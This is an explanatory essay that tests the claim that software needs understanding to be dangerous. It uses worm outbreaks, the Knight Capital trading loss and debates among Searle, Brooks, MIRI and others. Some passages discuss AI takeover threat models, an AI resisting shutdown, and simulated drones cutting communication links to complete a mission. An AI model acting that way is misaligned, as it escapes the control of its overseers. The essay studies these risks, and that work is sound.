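# Harm from software that understands nothing: worms, trading programs and recommender feeds as evidence about AI risk

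## Which claim about AI risk are these cases meant to refute?

Some critics of the idea of catastrophic AI hold that a machine must understand the world, or want something, before it can be dangerous by itself. Other philosophers and AI researchers answer with cases from the history of software. A computer worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone running it each time, can disable machines its author never heard of. Automated trading programs have lost fortunes in less than an hour. Engagement-ranked feeds, in which social media companies order posts or videos by how likely each user is to click, watch, reply or share, have been accused of spreading falsehood and anger. As far as anyone can tell, these programs had no beliefs or wishes. If they still did serious harm, then a lack of beliefs and wishes does not make software safe.

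How well this answer works depends on what the critics claimed, and their claims differed. The exchange that brought the cases into the debate began in 2014, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks from machines much more intelligent than people.

### Searle's argument from motives

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed Bostrom's book that October. He had argued for decades that running a program does not amount to having a mind. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape alone. With good enough rules, his written answers would be as good as a native speaker's. He would be doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he would still understand no Chinese,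 so he concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

In his review, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, Searle applied this reasoning to risk. As The Hedgehog Review (2014) summarizes the argument, he separated features of the world that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, from features that depend on people's attitudes, such as money, and put machine computation in the second group. When a person adds 2 and 2, the addition really takes place in that person's mind. A pocket calculator only passes through a series of electrical states, which count as addition because a conscious being reads them that way. (A skeptical blog post, *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), quotes the passage at length.) Searle took the same view of the psychological words people apply to computers. He held that Deep Blue, the IBM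 machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess, because it was conscious of nothing.

Searle anticipated the objection that behavior is what hurts people. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard quotes his answer in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014). Searle agreed that appropriate behavior is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly an airplane, nobody needs to care whether it is conscious. But he thought a malicious superintelligence was different, because people fear its motive, and that motive has to be real. He wrote, "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." He concluded that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency," and that the prospect of their rising up "all by themselves" is "not a real danger."

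These sentences suggest an argument about more than wording, though it goes a little further than Searle's own text. A person who wants something and finds one way of getting it blocked will look for another, including ways that nobody prepared. If a computer only behaves as if it had motives, and only as far as its designers arranged, then nothing inside it will keep the behavior going once events depart from their plan. Such a machine might break something, but it would not make a sustained effort to do harm.

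Searle limited his claim in two ways. He accepted that an artifact could have a mind. Just as an artificial heart pumps blood without muscle tissue, an artificial brain might produce consciousness in some other material, provided it duplicated what brains do rather than just simulating it. He also granted that machines without minds could kill on a vast scale. It is easy, he wrote, to imagine a conscious mind programming robots "to kill every recognizable human in sight." But he called it unrealistic to think that computers would set out to do so on their own, because he held that they have no beliefs or desires to act on.

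### Arguments from bodies and from the open world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar verdict a month later, drawing on a product that his company iRobot had sold. *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), his article on the website Robohub, uses the Roomba, a floor-cleaning robot, to illustrate how little a competent machine may know. The Roomba cleans on a schedule, copes with moved furniture, and keeps away from stairs. When its acoustic sensors pick up dirt rattling through the suction system, it circles the spot until the rattling drops below a set threshold. Yet it does not know that houses exist, and it does not distinguish a person from any other obstacle.

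The Roomba lacks grounded understanding, a grasp of what symbols stand for in the world. Researchers call the task of giving a machine this understanding the symbol grounding problem, and Brooks judged that decades of work had made little progress on it. He wrote that a successfully malevolent AI would need an intent, a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them. He thought this would most likely take centuries. Searle held that a program could never supply real motives, however well it performed. Brooks instead made a forecast about engineering, so machines that outwitted people would be evidence against it whether or not anyone thought them conscious.

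Other critics argue that grounded understanding comes from being alive. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, compares algorithms with living cells. A cell constantly makes its own parts, so it has a goal of its own, to stay alive, while an algorithm's objective always comes from someone else. A cell's coded instructions and physical machinery also produce each other, whereas software runs in isolation from its hardware and affects or senses the physical world only through users, sensors and motors that other people provide. Finally, a cell lives in what Jaeger calls a large world, where most problems are not defined in advance, whereas an algorithm works in a small world, where someone has already defined the variables and what counts as success. Even a bacterium, for example, has to tell nutrients from toxins.

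Jaeger concluded from this that algorithms will for the foreseeable future depend on human beings "to mediate their effect on the world," and that autonomous general AI at large outside its prepared environment is "extremely unlikely." He still called regulation urgent and urged people to watch "the pernicious effects narrow AI can have" on human behavior, narrow AI being software for a limited range of tasks. His argument from biology to safety depends almost entirely on the point about large worlds, because where an algorithm's goal came from does not determine how capably the algorithm will pursue it.

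In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that a computer could run. In a shorter essay, *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, they add that an AI "will never develop a will," since nobody can model the will either, and they dismiss talk of superintelligence as science fiction. The same essay lists real dangers, including private systems such as Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that manipulate what people perceive and prefer. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, accepts their impossibility claim but rejects the comfort they draw from it, because people who trust automatic systems blindly lose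 the skills they need when those systems fail.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a more recent paper, directs the argument at two of Bostrom's premises. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is that most final goals give a system reason to gather resources and protect itself. The paper argues that neither applies to real-world intelligence because of the frame problem, the difficulty a computation has in telling which of countless facts are relevant to what it is about to do.

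Each author holds that a system without grounded understanding cannot be seriously dangerous by itself. This claim is the grounding requirement. Each author takes the source of such understanding to be consciousness, a body, a history of acting in the world, or some combination of these. Most of the confusion in the debate arises because "seriously dangerous by itself" can mean several things.

### The Knight Capital reply

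Hibbard gave the earliest answer to Searle in September 2014, before the review's October cover date. He said that Searle had things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in what it does, and a computer that drives a car can hurt people without any malice. This was a little unfair to Searle. He had called behavior irrelevant where the inner processes are wrong, but he was discussing how to build an artificial brain, not whether machines are dangerous.

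In January 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, replied to Searle and Brooks in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. MIRI argued that both men had mistaken Bostrom's scenario for a film plot in which machines acquire pride or resentment and rebel. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI becomes steadily better at prediction and planning, and it treats people as resources or competition because the plans it ranks highest have that result. Bostrom had said in a note that "true intentionality," the property that makes a belief or a desire about something, seemed irrelevant to his concerns. MIRI gave the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because of defective code. MIRI wrote that the programs were not malicious but "merely efficient at what they did," which was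 not what their programmers intended.

According to MIRI itself, Bostrom's argument makes three assumptions. The first is that faulty code can have consequences in the real world. The second is that someone could build a program that does with physical objects in general what Deep Blue does with chess pieces. The third is that a mismatch between the intended code and the actual code need not cripple the program. Knight Capital's trading loss is good evidence for the first assumption and a modest illustration of the third, since the faulty code kept working quickly. It doesn't support the second, which Brooks, Jaeger, and Landgrebe and Smith dispute.

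Deep Blue illustrates optimization, a process that pushes a situation toward a narrow set of outcomes from many starting points and despite disturbances. It steers a chess game toward the small fraction of positions that count as wins, against an opponent who is trying to prevent it. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue directs a robotic knight that can crush people. A person in that position would care which outcomes the machine promotes and how good it is at promoting them, not whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

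People rarely manage to write down everything they want, so they usually give such a system a proxy to maximize instead, a measurable quantity such as clicks. MIRI quotes a reply to Brooks by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who described the problem mathematically. If a system controls *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* < *n*, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad for them.

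In a toy example of the mechanism, the clicks *c* on a feed fall slightly as the accuracy *a* of its posts rises, so that *c* = 50 − 0.1*a*, where *a* ranges from 0 to 100. A system that maximizes *c* alone will set *a* to 0, and it does not need to understand what accuracy is to do so. Lowering *a* from 100 to 0 gains only ten clicks, but the system does it anyway because the objective gives accuracy no weight. Russell's "often" is needed because if accuracy had no effect on clicks, maximizing clicks would not push accuracy in either direction.

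Later writers have repeated this reply and added new cases. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, raises the objection that "unthinking algorithms" already steer what people perceive. *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, blames high-frequency trading algorithms for a sudden market crash and YouTube's recommender for promoting misinformation. It treats the debate over machine consciousness as a distraction from such harms.

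The Brookings commentary also shows how easily the reply can overreach. It describes its cases as "perfect execution of programmed objectives," in which systems eliminate the obstacles to their goals, including people. Knight Capital would not fit that description, because its code was defective. The commentary's own main examples, the crash and the recommender, don't fit either, because neither, as Brookings recounts them, involved a program removing anyone who stood in its way. The closest it comes is a remark that simulated military drones may cut communication links that block a mission. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is more careful. It argues that catastrophic AI risk requires neither consciousness nor hostility, but also warns that familiar technical failures, including financial algorithms that amplify instability, do not establish an existential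 threat.

### What a single case can refute

The grounding requirement is the universal claim that no system lacking grounded understanding can by itself do *D*, where *D* is the dangerous thing in question. One such system that does *D* by itself is enough to refute it. But if a critic uses *D* to mean "form and carry out a plan against humanity," a trading loss does not refute the claim. A successful refutation removes one reason for thinking that systems without understanding are safe, but it does not show that any particular system is dangerous.

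The authors above fill in *D* differently, and it helps to give the resulting claims separate names.

The harm version is the claim that no system does large harm without grounded understanding. A single example of a system that did large harm without such understanding is enough to refute it. Hardly any careful author holds this version. The killing robots Searle describes are mindless and do enormous harm. Jaeger warns about narrow AI, and Landgrebe and Smith warn about social media platforms, which they say run on software with no will. Luciano Floridi, whose book *The 4th Revolution* Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know. He wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the pressing problem is what people's surroundings increasingly enable those systems to achieve. The harm version survives mostly as a popular impression.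 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists something close to it, the belief that misaligned AI could pose no threat without being conscious, as a common misconception. Citing the damage from a worm is therefore not enough to refute Searle, because he had already given up the harm version.

On the unintended-harm version of the claim, a system without grounded understanding causes large harm only when someone intended that harm. A counterexample must therefore also be a case where nobody intended the harm. Knight Capital is a good example, if $440 million counts as a large loss, because the firm that lost the money was the one running the programs.

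Defenders of the unintended-harm version are harder to find. Searle did not say that mindless machines do great harm only when a conscious mind has programmed them to, so his concession does not commit him to this version. The political theorist Peter Levine comes nearest in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*. In Levine's summary, computers have no will and so pose no danger except insofar as people misuse them. Whether that rules out unintended harm depends on what "misuse" covers. Levine compares computers to carbon-burning fires and nuclear reactions, and he counts climate change among the evil results of human behavior, although nobody set out to warm the planet. If misuse includes careless use, his claim is about who bears responsibility, and the Knight Capital case cannot refute it, because people wrote the code and switched it on.

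On the pursuit version of the claim, only a system with grounded understanding can keep pursuing a goal through changing conditions and against resistance. This version bears on Bostrom's scenario, and it is where the critics agree most. Brooks expected that a malevolent AI would need to understand people to outwit them. Jaeger denied that algorithms can cope outside the small world that people define for them, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a similar argument from the frame problem. Landgrebe and Smith deny that a machine could have a will at all. A counterexample would have to be a program without grounded understanding that kept working toward some end after its circumstances changed and while people were trying to stop it. Knight Capital's programs, as MIRI describes them, did not do this. A worm is a more promising candidate, because it encounters computers its author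 never saw and administrators who want to remove it.

Some current authors make a weaker claim than the pursuit version, that consciousness raises the risk but is not necessary for it. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that provably non-conscious AI would be safer, in part because a system with good grounds to believe itself non-conscious would have less reason to resist being shut down. The paper concedes in a footnote that such a system might still resist for unselfish reasons, such as a greater good. Because this claim allows for resistance without consciousness, an example of a non-conscious system resisting shutdown would not refute it. The remaining question is how much consciousness raises the risk, and single cases are poor evidence on that.

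Searle's argument fits the pursuit version awkwardly. He allowed that a computer conscious of nothing can fly an airplane, drive a car and win at chess. By the same reasoning, such a computer might do everything a determined enemy would do, and Searle could insist only that it felt no enmity. Read this way, his argument is about which descriptions of a machine are literally true, so no event could refute it, and it gives no reason to expect safety. But Searle offered it as a reassurance about what will happen, and for that he also needs the premise that machines without real motives will not act persistently as if they had them. Worms, trading programs and feeds can count as evidence against that premise, though they have no bearing on whether a computer ever literally wants anything.

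## How do worms spread, and how much damage have they done?

A very small program can do serious harm. The Slammer worm, released on January 25, 2003, was 376 bytes long, shorter than most paragraphs. It had no list of targets, no instructions to damage anything, and no way to check whether a copy had arrived. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that it infected at least 75,000 computers and reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It also disabled cash machines and led to canceled flights.

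### How Slammer found new machines

Slammer depended on an exploit, code that uses a flaw in other software to make a computer do something its owner did not allow. Slammer's exploit used a flaw in SQL Server, a Microsoft database program, and in its desktop version. The security researcher David Litchfield found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a fix before the flaw became public. Six months later, many owners still hadn't installed it.

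A vulnerable computer that received Slammer's single packet of data ran the code inside it. For as long as the computer stayed on, the code repeatedly generated a number and sent a copy of itself to the internet address with that number.

Internet addresses were numbers of 32 binary digits, so there were 2^32 of them, or about 4.3 billion. If 75,000 machines were vulnerable, only about one address in 57,000 led to one. Slammer found them by trying many addresses quickly. In the early minutes, each copy sent an average of about 4,000 packets, or scans, per second, and the fastest copy the researchers observed sent 26,000. At 4,000 per second, a copy would hit a vulnerable machine roughly every 14 seconds.

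Earlier worms were slower because they waited for replies. Code Red, which spread in July 2001, opened a two-way connection to each address before it sent the harmful part. Most addresses never reply, so Code Red's copies spent most of their time waiting. Slammer could exploit the flaw in SQL Server with a single packet and no reply, so it sent copies as fast as the infected computer and its internet connection allowed.

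### The logistic model

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) had worked out how a worm of this kind should spread, using Code Red as their example. In their model, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, *a* is the share of them already infected, and *K* is the number of vulnerable machines that one copy of the worm finds per unit of time at the start, when hardly any are infected.

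At any moment *Na* machines are sending out copies. Each hits *K* vulnerable machines per unit of time, but a share *a* of those hits lands on machines that already have the worm, so only *K*(1 − *a*) of them count. In a short time *dt*, the number of infected machines therefore grows by

*N da* = (*Na*) × *K*(1 − *a*) *dt*.

Dividing both sides by *N dt* gives

*da/dt* = *Ka*(1 − *a*).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in which everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else. Its solution is *a* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*K*(*t* − *T*))), where *T* is the time when half of the vulnerable machines are infected. While *a* is small, the factor 1 − *a* is close to 1 and the number of infected machines grows exponentially, doubling every ln(2)/*K* ≈ 0.693/*K* units of time. As *a* approaches 1, growth slows because more of the scans reach machines that are already infected.

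For a worm that scans at random, *K* is the number of scans per second multiplied by the chance that any one scan finds a vulnerable machine. For Slammer this gives

*K* ≈ 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.07 per second,

and a doubling time of 0.693/0.07, or about 10 seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, their preliminary report, measured 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take one second. The estimate is a little slow, perhaps because 75,000 is a minimum. With 88,000 vulnerable machines, the formula would give 8.5 seconds exactly.

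(The preliminary report also gives an initial compromise rate of seven machines per minute for each copy, and treats this as equivalent to the doubling time. In the equation above, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to a *K* of about five per minute. Seven is the number of doublings in a minute.)

One line of arithmetic with two rough inputs comes close to the observed speed of a worldwide outbreak. The calculation includes no information about individual targets because the worm used none after its release. To spread, it needed a high scanning rate and enough machines with the same flaw.

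### How the worm slowed itself down

In the model, every copy keeps scanning at the same rate, but Slammer's copies soon did not. A worm that followed the model, starting from one machine and doubling every 8.5 seconds, would reach half of its 75,000 targets in about two minutes and twenty seconds, and 90 percent in under three minutes. The measurements matched the model closely at first, then leveled off abruptly.

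Congestion slowed the worm's spread. Infected machines that shared an internet connection competed for the same capacity, so each new copy added fewer scans than the one before. If all 75,000 machines had kept up the early average of 4,000 scans per second, they would have sent 300 million scans per second. The actual peak, about three minutes into the outbreak, was a little over 55 million. Some networks shut down under the load, which removed the copies inside them from the outbreak.

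Slammer could not detect that the congestion it caused was slowing its spread, and it had no other way to spread. The same congestion also did the harm, by cutting whole organizations off from the internet, including many computers that didn't have the flaw.

### Why the faulty random numbers did not save the network

Slammer's author made mistakes in the part of the program that generated addresses, and they were bad enough that they might have crippled it. The program used a common method that calculates each number from the one before:

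*x*′ = (*ax* + *b*) mod *m*.

Here *a* and *b* are fixed constants (this *a* is not the infected share), and "mod *m*" means the remainder after division by *m*. With well-chosen constants, the sequence runs through all *m* possible numbers before it repeats. Slammer's value of *b* was wrong, so each copy cycled through only some of the internet's addresses.

For example, if *m* = 8, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, a copy that starts at 0 produces 0, 2, 4, 6 and then 0 again, so it never reaches an odd number. A copy that starts at 1 produces only 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the two copies together cover all eight numbers.

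Each copy of Slammer took its starting value from the number of milliseconds since its computer had last been switched on, so copies on different machines started in different places. A copy's chance of starting in a particular loop was proportional to the loop's length. Over many copies, every address was therefore about equally likely to receive a packet. Moore and colleagues concluded that without these varied starting values, the worm could never have reached large parts of the internet, however many machines it infected.

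The error mainly made it harder for researchers to count infections. Many copies of the worm cycled only through addresses the researchers weren't monitoring, so the 74,856 infected machines they recorded in the first half hour are a lower bound.

The first version of Code Red began to spread on July 12, 2001, through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Every copy used the same starting number to generate its list of addresses to attack. According to *Code-Red Worms*, by CAIDA, a San Diego research group that measures internet traffic, each newly infected machine therefore went through the same addresses in the same order, and kept trying machines that already had the worm or were immune to it. The worm spread slowly and did very little damage. A week later someone released a second version that chose its starting numbers at random, with almost all of the rest of the code unchanged.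 It infected more than 359,000 machines in under fourteen hours.

### Comparing Slammer with Code Red

Staniford and colleagues fitted their equation to the second version of Code Red and found a *K* of about 1.8 per hour. With 359,000 vulnerable machines, the formula for *K* then gives a rate of only about six scans per second per copy.

| | Code Red, second version | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | about 4 kilobytes | 376 bytes |
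| Machines infected | more than 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Scans per second per copy | about 6 (from *K*) | about 4,000 |
| *K* | 1.8 per hour | about 0.08 per second (from the doubling time) |
| Doubling time | about 23 minutes (from *K*) | 8.5 seconds |

Moore and colleagues give Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes, but *K* = 1.8 implies 23 minutes. By either figure, Slammer spread more than a hundred times as fast, even though it had about a fifth as many machines to find. It spread faster because it was written not to wait for replies, which let it scan faster.

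Code Red also allows a test of the other factor in *K*, the number of vulnerable machines. The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC at the end of July 19 and to start again the next month. Some infected computers had clocks set to the wrong date, so they kept spreading the worm until August 1, when it broke out a second time. Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation again and found that *K* had dropped to about 0.7 per hour. Since the program was the same, they inferred that owners had repaired enough servers in eleven days to reduce the number of vulnerable ones to a little under 40 percent of its July level.

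So the danger from the same code depended on how many people had installed the patch. This makes it hard to say how dangerous a worm is by itself, which critics of AI risk would need to do. On a network with 100 vulnerable machines, Slammer would have doubled about every two hours, and an administrator could have dealt with it in a morning.

### What the authors of worms intended

Slammer and Code Red spread without understanding what they were doing, so if they did a lot of damage, the harm version of the grounding requirement is false. To test the unintended-harm version, we also need evidence about what the people who wrote the worms intended.

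Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organization GovAI, distinguish between an attacker's goals, the side effects the attacker foresaw, and accidents. They review seventeen major worms released between 1999 and 2017. About a quarter of the attacks were clearly for money, and another quarter may have aimed at broad destruction. Nobody knows the motive in about 30 percent of cases. Only four of the worms destroyed data. The rest did damage in other ways, often by flooding networks with traffic.

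The Morris worm of November 1988 is older than all of these. It infected about 10 percent of the computers then on the internet, according to Staniford and colleagues' slides for a talk on their paper *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002). Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote the worm to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, according to the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991. He designed it to use little computing time so that it would not interfere with normal work.

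Before copying itself to a computer, the Morris worm checked whether a copy was already there. Its author, Robert Morris, worried that administrators would block the worm by faking a positive answer, so he had it make a new copy anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often the check would occur, and copies piled up on the same machines until many of them crashed or stopped responding. The logistic equation leaves out this harm, because in it, infecting a machine a second time has no effect.

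Morris meant his program to spread to computers without their owners' consent, but nothing in the court's account suggests that he meant to crash them. This makes the Morris worm one of the clearest examples of unintended harm from a worm. The harm may not have been large by later standards. The court estimated that dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and a little more than $53,000.

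Code Red was written to make infected machines flood the White House website with traffic from the 20th to the 28th of each month. It also put the words "Hacked by Chinese" on some web pages. CAIDA says that the second version of the worm still did this, but Staniford and colleagues say that its author had removed the feature. Other damage seems to have been accidental. Routers, modems and printers with built-in web pages crashed or restarted when a copy of Code Red arrived, although the worm could not infect them.

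Most of the harm from Slammer came from its side effects. Moore and colleagues list canceled flights, interference with elections, and failures in part of Bank of America's ATM network. In Bellevue, Washington, the data-entry terminals for emergency calls stopped working. Most of these problems occurred because an infected machine inside the organization sent packets so fast that it filled the shared connection or crashed the network equipment.

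Slammer's author very probably did not plan these particular failures, since nothing in the code concerned banks, airlines or emergency services. But anyone who writes a program to send packets as fast as possible can expect it to clog some networks. Nobody had claimed responsibility, and the researchers found almost no clues to the author's identity or motive. Halstead and Righetti reason that when a worm offered no obvious way to make money, its author probably wanted either to cause broad destruction or to show off. Slammer is therefore strong evidence that a program can do harm without understanding, but much weaker evidence that it can do harm nobody wanted.

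A group of Ukrainian criminals released the Conficker worm in 2008, and it infected around ten million computers. They had apparently hoped to make money from this network of machines, but the worm spread further than they intended and attracted so much attention from security experts that they never dared to use the network for a major attack.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two most damaging worms on record appeared within a few weeks of each other in 2017. Both used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had published that April.

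WannaCry came first, in May. It encrypted the files on infected computers and demanded payment to restore them. It reached about 230,000 machines, including many in England's National Health Service, before a researcher triggered a kill switch in its code about seven hours into the attack. Halstead and Righetti attribute the attack to North Korea and think its aim was to raise money. They class the severe economic harm as a side effect the attackers foresaw.

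WannaCry failed as a way to raise money. Because of errors in its code and payment system, its accounts received only about $250,000, and North Korea may not have been able to collect all of it. The worm did at least several thousand times that much damage. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who found the kill switch, has suggested that WannaCry may have escaped before its creators meant to release it, because the code still had flaws.

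NotPetya followed in June. Its ransom demand was fake, because victims had no way to recover their files. Halstead and Righetti attribute the worm to Russia, which was in active conflict with Ukraine, and believe it was meant to damage Ukraine. They say its creators limited its reach by using the leaked exploit to spread it within an organization's network but not from one organization to another.

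That limit did not keep the damage inside Ukraine. NotPetya got in through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that the shipping company Maersk had on a single computer at its Ukrainian office. From there the worm spread through Maersk's global network and nearly wiped out all of the company's data. One key backup server survived because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline shortly before. The drug company Merck and the delivery company FedEx also suffered heavy losses, and the worm damaged companies in Russia too. About three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate about 670,000 infections worldwide, though this figure rests on a claim by one anonymous expert.

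### How much the damage came to

Halstead and Righetti found only one study of NotPetya's cost that explains its method, by the economist Matteo Crosignani and colleagues (2023). Crosignani and colleagues counted $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight large companies outside Ukraine. They then compared firms that depended on those companies with similar firms that did not, and estimated that customers further down the supply chain had lost $7.3 billion in revenue, for a total of $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars.

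The true cost could be higher or lower. When one shipping company stops, its rivals may pick up the business, which would make the loss to society smaller than the loss to the victims and their customers. But the study leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies. Halstead and Righetti also made an estimate from the Ukrainian finance minister's statement that NotPetya had cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP. After adjusting for differences in income between countries, they got only $2.6 billion for the world. They put little trust in this estimate, partly because the news article that reported the minister's statement also quoted the head of Ukraine's cyber police calling such calculations "rather arbitrary". They settle on a figure on the order of $10 billion.

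Halstead and Righetti had even less evidence for WannaCry. They took NotPetya's cost per infected machine, roughly $17,000, and assumed that WannaCry's was no higher, since it did less damage to each machine. Multiplying by 230,000 machines gave an upper limit of about $4 billion. Extrapolating from published costs for English hospitals gave about $1 billion. The hospital figures are also uncertain, because one study estimated the cost to the health service at £6 million and the British government estimated it at £92 million. They give a range of $1 billion to $4 billion, and use $1 billion as their headline figure.

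These estimates are uncertain, but even the lowest one for NotPetya is almost six times Knight Capital's loss. Every version of the harm claim is false unless "large" means well beyond billions of dollars.

NotPetya also counts against the unintended-harm version. The $9.1 billion estimate starts entirely from companies outside Ukraine, the country the attackers were apparently trying to hurt. A defender could fairly reply that the attackers did mean to wipe computers, just not so many of them or in those places, but this supports only the weaker claim that someone intended harm of the same kind. Halstead and Righetti say only that a substantial part of the damage "may have been accidental," and the attackers may have foreseen damage to foreign companies with offices in Ukraine and not minded. But foreseeing and accepting damage is still different from setting out to cause it.

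Lists often give much larger figures for older worms, and these deserve little trust. A dataset compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer gives $67 billion for the MyDoom worm of 2004 and $65 billion for SoBig, which spread in 2003. Halstead and Righetti think both are substantial overestimates, and Johansmeyer warns that the sources are poor. Many are news sites and company blogs that repeat one another without any calculation. Where estimates differ, Johansmeyer uses the highest, to show that even on the worst figures, cyber risk is smaller than people think. At a single congressional hearing in November 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. For Melissa, an email worm of 1999, the damage figure is more than $1 billion in one source and more than $80 million in its author's plea agreement.

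Many of the largest early damage estimates come from one security firm, mi2g, which used a private model that nobody else could check. Critics argued that the firm had a financial interest in alarming numbers. Its figures imply that annual damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. Over the same period, a survey of American organizations run with the FBI found that losses grew 1.6-fold. Applying the survey's growth rate to mi2g's 1999 figure would give about $4 billion for 2003, instead of $120 billion. Halstead and Righetti conclude that estimates from before 2005 could be too high by a factor of ten or more. They are more confident about how far the early worms spread, because independent evidence supports many of the infection counts.

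Halstead and Righetti tried several ways of estimating how much worse the worms of 2017 could have been. WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours before the kill switch stopped it. If none of the vulnerable computers had been repaired, thirteen more hours of growth at that rate would have brought it to 444 million machines and, at the same cost per machine, $3.9 trillion in damage. They reject this figure as far too high. As in the logistic equation, growth slows as a worm runs out of new machines to infect, which gives defenders time to disconnect and repair the others. The cost per machine would also fall, because a company that has shut down after losing a tenth of its computers loses much less when the rest fail.

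A second method assumed that the whole world suffered the same proportional loss as Ukraine, which gave $408 billion. A third counted only the cost of replacing destroyed computers and gave $25 billion, although the report's inputs (100 million computers at $500 each) multiply to $50 billion. The insurance market Lloyd's had separately estimated that a hypothetical global ransomware worm would cause losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti judge that worst-case versions of WannaCry or NotPetya could have done damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017. Their figure is an informed guess about events that did not happen, so it can't serve as a case of harm as NotPetya can. It also applies to the computers of 2017, and security has improved since then.

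### Worms in software packages

Large outbreaks of the older kind became rare after 2005, as companies filtered email and installed security fixes automatically. Since 2025, worms have instead spread through the packages of ready-made code that programmers use to build software. A typical program relies on many of these packages, and developers' tools often download new versions without anyone reading the code.

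The best-known worm of this kind is Shai-Hulud. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages on npm, the largest public collection of packages for the JavaScript programming language (*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, 2025). The worm searched infected machines for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services and for GitHub, a site where developers store code, and sent what it found to the attacker. It also used stolen keys to publish infected versions of other packages, which spread it to the people who downloaded them.

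How fast such a worm spreads depends on whose keys it finds and how many other developers use their packages, not on random scanning, so the simple formula for *K* no longer applies. A single theft from the maintainer of a popular package can spread the worm further than thousands of thefts from developers whose packages nobody downloads.

In November 2025 a new version of the worm infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 GitHub code repositories in under a day, according to the news site CyberScoop. On May 11, 2026, a group called TeamPCP released a variant that began with packages from TanStack, a widely used set of tools for web developers. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, counted 84 malicious files across 42 of those packages within six minutes. By the end of the day it had found 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages. The worm's source code became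 public on May 12, and other attackers soon began making their own versions. A later variant compromised at least 868 packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

These worms stole keys and passwords, as their makers intended. They are further evidence against the harm version to the extent that the thefts led to large losses, but a count of infected packages doesn't show how much was lost. They do little to challenge the unintended-harm version, and the Morris worm and NotPetya are much better evidence against it.

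## How did trading programs run out of control?

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital's computers turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The unwanted positions cost the firm over $460 million, slightly more than the $440 million that MIRI quoted. Knight clearly wanted to avoid this loss, whereas people can only guess what some worm authors wanted.

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which contains findings by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator of the American stock market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

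On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and then mostly recovered in a little over half an hour. This flash crash is harder to explain, because the program that officials put at the center of it followed its user's instructions exactly.

### How Knight's old code lost count

Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders, which Knight called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send out ten child orders for 100 shares each.

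A program like this has to stop once the customer has all the shares. An old part of SMARS, called Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares from each child order that went through. When the total reached the size of the parent order, Power Peg stopped sending child orders.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter earlier in SMARS's sequence of steps. The move broke Power Peg, which Knight did not test afterward. The old code could still send child orders, but without a working total it could not stop once the customer's order was filled. In the example, Power Peg would fill the customer's 1,000 shares with ten child orders and then keep sending more.

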